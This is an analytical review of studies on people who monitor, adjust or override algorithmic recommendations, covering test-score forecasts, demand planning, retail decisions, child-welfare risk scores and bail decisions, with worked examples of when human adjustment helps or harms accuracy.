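The reassignment showed no advantage in working with a preferred source. Monitors changed 62% of the recommendations from a source they had chosen and 65% of those from one they had not, a difference that further tests did not confirm. Their adjustments were about equally large and accurate in both cases.

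### Whether monitors failed as an emergency brake

Monitors changed the least accurate recommendations less often than the rest, and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova looked at the worst quarter of recommendations, which missed by at least 26 percentiles. Monitors changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the bad recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. Both differences are statistically significant, and the pattern holds under other definitions of a large error. The researchers conclude that monitors fail to serve as an "emergency brake", a role that could make them worth having even if they add nothing on ordinary cases.

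The monitors didn't intervene more often on large errors than on small ones, but this doesn't show that they were careless. They saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did. If the model uses those facts well, its remaining errors come from things the profile leaves out, such as a private tutor or a bad night's sleep. If two students have identical profiles and a forecast of 55, but one scores 54 and the other 90, nobody reading the profiles could tell which forecast needs correcting. Even an ideal monitor would then intervene equally often on large and small errors.

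Monitors intervened slightly less on the large errors, but this could be due to something else about the students involved. Everyone saw the same 20 profiles with nearly the same recommendations, so the worst quarter probably covers about five students. The p-values are small because the study has thousands of decisions, but they are weak evidence about large errors in general if those errors all concern the same five students. Monitors were less likely to change very high or very low recommendations, for instance, so a few extreme forecasts among the five might explain the gap. The profiles also came in a fixed order, so tiredness would have had the same effect if the worst recommendations came late.

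The result does support the narrower conclusion that a monitor who has only the model's information is a poor safeguard against its largest errors. This applies to a reviewer who works from the same application file as the software, but not to the commuter who can see a burst pipe from her window. A fairer test of monitors would include large errors that a careful person could spot. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did, and even very experienced radiologists accepted many of the wrong suggestions.

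Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that the accuracy of adjustments may depend on the monitor's expertise and information. Their monitors were 24 years old on average, 54% studied at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and they needed explanations of items such as the PSAT, an American practice exam. An American maths teacher might have interpreted the profiles better. But the researchers suggest that experts might also have relied less on the recommendations, which would do more harm where the recommendations are hard to improve on. They also warn that monitors could do worse with a model that uses more inputs than a person can take in.

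### When free adjustment pays for itself

Unlike the Zurich participants, those studied by Dietvorst and colleagues performed better when they could modify the model, because the option made them more willing to use it instead of their own, much worse guesses. In Zurich, participants who turned down the algorithm got equally good advice from a person, so persuading more of them to use it could not improve accuracy, and their adjustments only made the forecasts worse. When Dietvorst and colleagues required everyone to use the model, in the first round of their Study 3, the unchanged forecasts were also the most accurate.

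The Zurich figures can show how bad the alternative must be before free adjustment is worthwhile. Let d be the number of percentiles by which the rejected alternative is worse than the algorithm. Under delegation, 34% of choices go to the alternative, and with free adjustment 27% do, but the adjustments add 0.6 to the error:

delegation: 17.4 + 0.34d

free adjustment: 17.4 + 0.27d + 0.6

Free adjustment gives the lower error only if 0.07d is more than 0.6, so d has to exceed about 8.6. The alternative would then miss by 26 percentiles. If the students were spread evenly over the percentiles, answering "50" for every student would give a slightly lower average error of 25.

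This calculation assumes that adjustments add 0.6 percentiles of error whichever source people use. That assumption fits the Zurich experiment, where monitors could also change the other person's forecasts, but not a workplace where people who decline the algorithm work alone and have no recommendation to adjust. If adjustments add error only for algorithm users, the average increase falls to 0.73 × 0.6, or 0.44 percentiles, and the break-even gap falls to 6.3. In Study 3 of the test-score experiments, people who chose to work alone missed by 6.3 percentiles more than people who used the model unchanged, so free adjustment would roughly break even there.

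The answer depends heavily on how much adoption rises. The table compares the rise in Zurich with the rise in Study 2 of the test-score experiments, keeping the loss from adjustments at 0.6.

| Rise in adoption | Break-even gap if everyone bears the loss | Break-even gap if only algorithm users bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 66% to 73% (Zurich) | 8.6 percentiles | 6.3 percentiles |
| 47% to 71% (Study 2) | 2.5 percentiles | 1.8 percentiles |

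With the larger rise, free adjustment is worthwhile even if the alternative is only modestly worse than the algorithm. The Study 2 rise came from capped adjustments, but uptake in that study barely depended on how tight the cap was. The second row is probably the better guide for a designer whose users could otherwise work alone, because the Zurich participants never had the choice to do so.

### Whether the loss appears in other tasks

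*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest check on the Zurich loss. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the Zurich monitors did.

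The results are in Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by how much performance typically varies. A negative number means the combination did worse than the baseline.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
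| The same, in tasks that create open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

So the Zurich loss is fairly typical of cases where the algorithm outperforms people, and the loss becomes a gain where people outperform the algorithm. The gain in creative work is less certain. It is based on 34 of the 370 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks.

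Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the reversal with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People may also see things in a photograph of a bird that the AI misses, which would make this a case of private information. The pooled data can't separate these explanations, and the experiments also differed in other ways.

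Which baseline to use depends on what would happen without the combination. The loss of 0.23 is the relevant average if an organisation could run the AI alone, and the gain of 0.64 is relevant if its staff would otherwise work unaided, though Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies reporting such gains. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular system. Many of the studies also treat all errors alike, so the averages could hide the benefit of a monitor who prevents a few disasters.

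A better model can improve the joint decisions of people and AI even if the combination falls below the baseline, because the baseline rises along with the model. Suppose people score 70%, an AI scores 60%, and together they score 75%. If a new AI scores 90% and the combination reaches 82%, the combination no longer beats both parties and trails the AI, but its decisions are better than before. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't support the inference in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of loose claims about human oversight, that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

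The same team has since updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and the analysis left out simple predictive models like the one in Zurich. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each of the main stages. Combinations did better where people and AI handled separate parts of the work, but that comparison is exploratory.

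The missing feedback may explain some of the losses. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Human–AI combinations averaged g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, relative to the better of the human or AI alone, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies where the AI also explained its output, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. One possible reason is that people need to see outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe.

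However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways. Feedback would also help less in a task like Zurich's, where outcomes are noisy and the monitor has no private information. At best, she would learn to make fewer or smaller changes. She would also see the algorithm's mistakes, which could lead her to stop using it, as happened in the 2015 experiments.

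### How other people receive monitored advice

Monitors often check forecasts for someone else to use, as when an analyst reviews a forecast for a manager. Human review might make the user more willing to rely on a forecast, whether or not it makes the forecast better.

*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared how people use advice from human-in-the-loop systems, algorithms and human experts. Participants expected the human-in-the-loop advice to be the most accurate, but did not use it more than the other advice. They used advice from any source more when told how accurate that source was, and relied most on the sources with the best accuracy figures. Cillo and colleagues conclude that organisations should demonstrate gains in accuracy instead of assuming that people prefer advice with a human in the loop.

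People may still underuse good advice even when they have accuracy figures. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, a University of Milano-Bicocca news article about research on advice-taking, reports that people struggle to judge how much weight to give advice in a particular decision, even when they know how able they and the adviser generally are. They fell furthest short of the best possible use of advice when the adviser was most skilled.

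## Forecasters and merchants who override company software

The volunteers in the test-score experiments had the same facts about each student as the model. People who work with forecasts for a living often have facts that their software lacks. A planner at a food manufacturer may know that a supermarket will run a promotion next month, while her software uses only past sales.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies to find out whether planners use such knowledge well. The companies were a national retailer and three manufacturers, of medicines, food and household cleaning products. Software forecast each product's sales every month, or every week at the retailer. Staff from forecasting, sales, marketing and production then met to discuss promotions, weather and stock,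 and changed the forecasts they thought were wrong. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed about 10%.

On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and they were more often in the wrong direction.

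### Upward and downward adjustments

The working-paper version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), breaks the errors down by direction. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases. The last column shows the error from a forecast that simply repeats the previous period's sales.

| Companies | Direction of change | Software alone | After the change | Repeating last period |
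|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers | Down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer | Up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Retailer | Down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

The manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points overall, which Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, call a modest improvement. Downward changes reduced the error by about 20 points, while upward changes increased it by about 10. Fildes and Goodwin blame the increase on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing tend to encourage. They estimate that a ban on upward changes would have raised the improvement to more than 20 points, but that figure seems to include only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the improvement would have been about 9 points.

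The averages also make upward changes look worse than they usually were. At the manufacturers, the median error on these forecasts fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad changes caused most of the added error. Percentage errors also penalize high forecasts more heavily, because a forecast can be too high by any amount but too low by at most 100% of actual sales. The measure doesn't fully explain the worse results for upward changes, however, because 34% of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of the downward ones.

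The retailer's results look very poor for a different reason. Its planners often entered the stock they needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, a planner might enter 550. Scoring that number as a sales forecast makes a cautious stock decision look like a mistake. Fildes and Goodwin still fault the retailer for never defining what its "forecasts" meant, since other managers could easily have taken them for expected sales.

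Planners can improve on the software without having private information. At the retailer, repeating last week's sales would have beaten both the software and the planners, so better software could have made the useful downward corrections without the planners. The evidence for private information is stronger at the manufacturers. When planners there lowered a forecast, their error was 26.6%, compared with 41.4% from repeating last month's sales, which suggests that they knew something about the month ahead. But their software used methods well short of best practice, and a better model might have closed part of the gap.

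Later research is less encouraging about what planners know. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half the products. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to react to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

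### Large and small adjustments

Larger adjustments were more likely to go in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones and the 50% expected by chance. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% for the larger ones and 63% for the smaller ones.

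Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts presented early on, before everyone gets tired.

A company might therefore forbid small changes rather than large ones. Fildes and colleagues tested this by cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments in data they had set aside. It did not reliably help. Average error rose for downward changes at both the manufacturers and the retailer, because many of the small changes were in the right direction. For upward changes, the main problem was large mistakes, which the rule did not affect. The better argument for forbidding small changes is the time they take. The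 pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time.

The researchers also tried halving every adjustment. This reduced the average error for upward changes from 42.5% to 38.1% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% at the retailer. For downward changes, it raised the average error from 29.8% to 49.3% at the manufacturers and from 23.6% to 27.8% at the retailer. A few extreme cases must account for most of the manufacturers' increase, since their median error for downward changes fell slightly.

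Fildes and colleagues got better results with a more flexible correction, which used past records to estimate how much weight to give each company's software and planners, separately for upward and downward changes.

| Companies | Direction of change | Planners' forecast | All changes halved | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers | Down | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
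| Retailer | Up | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer | Down | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

For the manufacturers' upward changes, even the estimated weights only reduced the average error to roughly the software's own 32.3%. Their downward changes needed almost no correction. Applying a single fraction to every change would therefore weaken the planners' best corrections in order to limit their worst ones. The researchers also warn that planners may put in less effort if they know the system will rewrite their numbers, or may exaggerate their changes to compensate.

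Few of these planners had much chance to learn from their past changes, because the software gave them no reliable measure of whether those changes had helped. Three of the four systems had a place for notes, but planners wrote them so erratically that they could not rely on them to explain old adjustments.

### A cap on a promotion forecast

In an invented example, a shop's software forecasts sales of 1,000 bottles of a soft drink every week. In 51 ordinary weeks, its errors are spread evenly between 100 bottles too few and 100 too many, so it misses by 50 on average. In the remaining week, the shop runs a half-price promotion, which is missing from the software's data, and sells 1,600 bottles. The planner knows about the promotion and raises that week's forecast by 500. She also habitually moves the forecast up or down by 40 bottles in every ordinary week.

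With errors spread in this way, a random change of *x* bottles adds *x*²/200 bottles to the average miss, as long as *x* is no more than 100. A habitual change of 40 bottles therefore adds 8.

| Rule | Total error, ordinary weeks | Error, promotion week | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 2,550 | 600 | 3,150 |
| Any change allowed | 2,958 | 100 | 3,058 |
| Changes capped at 50 | 2,958 | 550 | 3,508 |
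| Changes capped at 20 | 2,652 | 580 | 3,232 |
| Only changes of 100 or more allowed | 2,550 | 100 | 2,650 |

The cap of 50 is the worst rule in the table. It lets every habitual change through and blocks nine-tenths of the promotion correction.

The best cap depends on which kind of change the planner makes. In the promotion week, each bottle added to the cap removes a bottle of error until the cap reaches 500, so any lower cap leaves some avoidable error. In the ordinary weeks, the added error grows with the square of the cap until the cap reaches 40, so the best cap is zero. This planner makes both kinds of change. With a cap of 40 or more, her habitual changes add 408 bottles of error a year, so she improves on the software only if the cap is above 408. With a cap of c bottles, where c is below 40, they add 51c²/200 bottles of error, which is less than the c bottles she removes in the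 promotion week only if c is under 4. Any cap between 4 and 408 bottles therefore makes the shop's forecasts worse than the software's alone.

A tight cap on adjustments did little harm in the test-score experiments because participants had no promotion to correct for, but it can do a lot of harm in a company that has even one such event a year. A loose cap might still be worthwhile to guard against typing errors and wild optimism. In this example, the planner could add up to 1,200 bottles in the promotion week and still forecast more accurately than the software, so a cap of about 1,000 would block few useful corrections.

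The minimum of 100 bottles does best here partly because every small change in the example is useless and every large one is sound. Planners' changes in the four companies followed this pattern less neatly, and a planner can get past a minimum by making her changes bigger. A company could instead allow large changes only for reasons on a list, such as a promotion or a lost customer. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every adjustment. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively.

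### Merchants and the age of a product

Records of past forecasts show how good the overrides were, but an experiment can measure how the right to override affects profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes one at a car spare-parts retailer. The retailer's merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool that helped choose which products to stop stocking.

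Overall, the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. But merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones.

One plausible reason is that a new part has a short sales history, so the tool has little data to use. A merchant may know that a popular car is about to reach the age when it needs that part. For an old part, the tool has years of sales data and the merchant has less to add. She may also be reluctant to drop a product that used to sell well. The results fit these explanations but don't test them.

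The average loss from overrides depends on the retailer's mix of products, so a shop with many new lines might gain from them. A company could also let merchants override the tool only on growing products. It should test this rule first, because a product that looks mature may be about to grow again.

Field data from another large retailer show a similar pattern. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a research team's summary of its work, reports that managers could improve forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little past data or a lot of uncertainty. It also reports that overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives. A rule based only on the product would miss these harmful overrides, since a manager under pressure can make a bad override on any product.

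### Workers' forecasts inside an algorithm

If workers know something useful, a company can ask them for it before the algorithm decides, instead of letting them override the algorithm freely. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tried this with a drinks vending machine business in the Tokyo area. Each week his algorithm chose which drinks to put in each machine, then used that week's sales to update its estimates of how well each drink would sell.

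The algorithm increased revenue in simulations. Revenue did not rise in the field experiment because on average the workers did not follow the algorithm's advice, according to a summary of the study by HKUST (2023), a Hong Kong university. The workers had a financial incentive to raise sales, but they said they did not follow the advice mainly because of the extra work, according to HKUST's note for managers (2022).

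Extra work is a different obstacle from lost confidence in the algorithm. Letting a worker adjust an instruction won't persuade her to follow it if she would rather not unload and refill a machine. If anything, the right to override gives her an easy way to avoid the work. The company could make fewer changes to each machine, or pay workers for the time the changes take.

For some workers, Kawaguchi asked how well they expected new products to sell and used their answers as the algorithm's starting estimates. These workers followed the advice slightly more often. High performers had been more likely than others to ignore advice that didn't use their forecasts, but they were more likely to follow it once it did. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because performance wasn't randomly assigned.

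Using a forecast as a starting estimate also limits the harm it can do. In a simplified version, suppose a worker expects a new drink to sell 20 cans a week, and the algorithm gives her forecast as much weight as four weeks of sales. The drink then sells 12 cans a week for 12 weeks. The estimate becomes

(4 × 20 + 12 × 12) / 16 = 14

Her error has shrunk from 8 cans to 2. If she had been allowed to override the algorithm, she might have kept the drink in the machine all season. The drawback is that she gives her information only once, so a forecast from May won't help if the office next to a machine closes in July.

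The rise in compliance, meaning how often workers carried out the algorithm's instructions, is also a poor measure of how much the company gained. Kawaguchi found that workers avoided adopting the algorithm's choices on the machines with the most customers. Following the algorithm on a quiet machine counts as much towards compliance as following it on a busy one, but has less effect on sales.

### Instructions that allow for packers' habits

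At warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, packers get instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. The algorithm is designed to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers sometimes ignored these instructions, often by taking a larger box. Items that fit a box perfectly on a computer may take a lot of careful arranging by hand.

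Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicted which packages packers were likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the original algorithm, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, on the university news site Olin Blog, puts the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

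The fall in switching is weaker evidence of improvement than the fall in packing time. If the new instruction is to use the box the packer would have taken anyway, compliance rises even though she does the same thing as before. The time saving shows a real benefit, perhaps because she no longer has to try the small box before fetching another. A full comparison would also subtract the cost of any extra cardboard and shipping space.

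This approach suits habits frequent enough to predict. It can't anticipate when a packer will find a damaged item, so packers still need the right to depart from the instructions. They kept that right in the experiment and still used it on almost a quarter of the targeted packages.

### Useful adoption and counted adoption

Companies often measure adoption by what their software records, such as how many recommendations employees accept or how many questions they type into an AI assistant. This counted adoption can differ from useful adoption, which is use that improves the work. Two workplace studies show how measuring use can reduce useful adoption or inflate counted adoption.

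Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images. For each image, they chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. Almog told them that an HR specialist would rate their performance and that 30% of workers would be invited back at double pay. The specialist would see only final accuracy for a randomly chosen control group, but for others would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

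Workers who knew that their switching would be visible switched less often, in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers didn't get better at choosing when to switch. They made about 4.3 fewer switches per 100 images and got 2.7 fewer answers right, so most of the switches they avoided would have corrected a mistake.

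The workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge them only on how accurately they would do the same AI-assisted job. Some learned that the specialist had been told about their strong record on the platform, but this did not remove the effect. Almog found signs that the workers feared looking unsure of their own judgment, and this fear may have been realistic. When workers later rated one another, their own pay depended on the accuracy of the person they rated, yet they marked someone down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

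A company needs records of overrides to find people who follow bad advice or reject good advice. But it could keep those records away from the managers who decide on pay and promotion, or show managers only whether each person's final decisions were right.

Some companies do the reverse and require employees to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and fines for repeated ones. Another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April, and 9.1% in May.

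The target got employees to use the assistant, but it also led to many pointless queries. Of those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and classed 31% as repeated or unrelated to work.

In July headquarters cut the target to 100 after employees complained about the time it took. It announced the change in an informal memo, so some branches switched at once, others switched later and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. The researchers used these differences to estimate the effect of the lower target. Monthly queries fell by 29 per employee, or about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up roughly nine-tenths of the fall. The change in useful queries was small and not statistically significant. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the more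 than 500 sales staff whose results the researchers could track.

The branches did not switch at random, so those that acted on the memo quickly may have been better run in other ways. Sales in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Saved time alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the sales increase. If each of the 26 or so pointless queries took two minutes, the lower target would save less than an hour a month, whereas 7% of a working month is about a day and a half. Gong and colleagues suggest that employees also moved to more valuable uses of the assistant. Relief from a month-end rush, when sales staff may be trying to close deals, might also have helped.

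The comparison is between targets of 200 and 100 queries, so it does not show whether the company needed any target once employees had tried the assistant. A manager who tracked only the number of queries would have seen the drop as a failure.

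## Officials who may overrule a risk score

Judges and social workers can overrule a statistical tool's risk score, but much of the evidence on whether they were right to do so is missing. A judge who overrules a score and keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, social workers who decide not to visit a family don't learn what a visit would have found. A planner who overrides a sales forecast, by contrast, soon finds out how much the shop sold.

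This is called the selective-labels problem because the official's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. In the invented example below, a judge and an algorithm each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release before trial. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended release | 72 people, 9 with misconduct | 8 people, outcome unknown |
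| Algorithm recommended detention | 8 people, 3 with misconduct | 12 people, outcome unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The algorithm's rate could be from 11.25% to 21.25%, depending on how many of the eight people whom only the judge detained would have misbehaved if released. Her overrides lowered the misconduct rate if more than three would have, and raised it if fewer than three would have. The court's records can't show how many would have, because all eight were detained.

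### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate ("screen in"). In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. Two models use administrative records, such as past contact with welfare services and the courts, to predict whether the county will place a child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, but the worker can still screen the report out if a supervisor approves.

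After the launch, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers saw some wrong scores, though most were correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers followed the wrong scores. They recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the worker's decision. This partly solves the problem of missing outcomes, because a corrected score exists even for families nobody visited. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

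Workers responded to the tool. The share of all reports they screened in stayed at about 45%, but among reports whose correct placement score was 18 or more, it rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. However, they didn't follow the scores blindly. They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers responded more clearly to scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county accepted more than half of the first group for services, and 15% of the second. This check covers only the families that workers screened in, so it can't show how many children they missed.

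The result for mistaken labels is weaker than it looks because the mislabelled reports carried less risk than correctly labelled ones, so workers would probably have screened in fewer of them anyway. Nobody knows how many of the 57% they would have screened out without the label.

The result for low scores may also be flawed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that records change as a case develops, for example when a different adult becomes the suspected abuser. If an investigation turned up information that raised the recalculated score, the worker would seem to have spotted an error that did not exist when she took the call. The researchers think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

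The workers were well placed to catch errors, if they did catch any, because they had heard the call, could open the correct records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The Zurich monitors had only the model's facts and none of these advantages. Showing the workers the inputs behind the score might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded them that they no longer needed to look at the records. Workers who have always had a score might also check the records less.

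### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny data can't show whether the tool made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a Colorado county with a randomised trial of 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. They could look up a risk score for only a random set of households. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely the county was to remove the child from home within two years. It used past records but not the new allegation. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it at least 73% of the time when it was available.

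The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records. Those records cover families the teams screened out as well as those they investigated, which largely solves the selective-labels problem, although hospital visits are an imperfect sign of abuse.

| Hospital outcome | Without the score | With the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.068 |
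| Index of six possible signs of harm, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |

The index fell by about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The evidence for this fall is moderate. The researchers registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, and no single measure was significant at the 5% level. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, with p-values up to 0.10. The number of new reports about the children did not fall significantly.

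Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. But when the score was available, the children they screened out had fewer signs of harm later, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The teams seem to have chosen better without following the score more closely. With the score available, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the summary freed the teams from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

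Both groups in the trial had full discretion, so it directly measures only what a score adds to human judgment. Measuring what human judgment adds to a score would have required a group in which the algorithm decided alone, which the law ruled out. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that group's outcomes from children whose teams didn't see a score. They assumed that the algorithm would have selected the 30% with the highest scores for investigation. Where the team's decision matched the algorithm's, they used the child's actual outcome. Where only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm would have selected the child, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

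Teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate for any realistic benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the assumption in the algorithm's favour, this is decent evidence that the teams' discretion did no harm. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

The trial also gives a reason to doubt the value of compulsory investigations for the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and were screened out, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above it when they had the tool. With the tool in use, compulsory investigations of these children would therefore have had less harm left to prevent.

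### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most overrides in bail hearings made decisions worse. The study covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant and the judge decides. The law there allows judges to consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct, so misconduct is a fair measure of their decisions.

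The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because defendants get a judge more or less at random, so judges see similar people on average. In the invented example at the start of this section, the judge released 90% of the people whom the algorithm would release, and 12.5% of those she released misbehaved. Suppose a stricter colleague releases 80% of a similar group, and 11.5% of those released misbehave. If each extra ten points of release adds one point of misconduct, releasing the whole group would give a rate of 13.5%. This is the estimated rate for the algorithm, and it is lower than the judge's 15%.

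The actual study extrapolates from many judges and repeats the exercise at many score cut-offs, to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A strict judge therefore doesn't look better than the algorithm just because she releases fewer people. The weak point is the extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone in the group, but the researchers got similar results when they extrapolated in other ways, including one that only puts upper and lower bounds on the unknown outcomes.

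On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

A court couldn't have picked out the skilled 10% of judges from their files. They resembled the other judges in age, background, politics and years of experience, except that far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The less skilled judges did worse than their imitation, but the skilled judges did better, so whatever they added to those facts was useful.

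The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and judges' survey answers may not match what they do in court.

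Public scrutiny did not make judges better at using the algorithm. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

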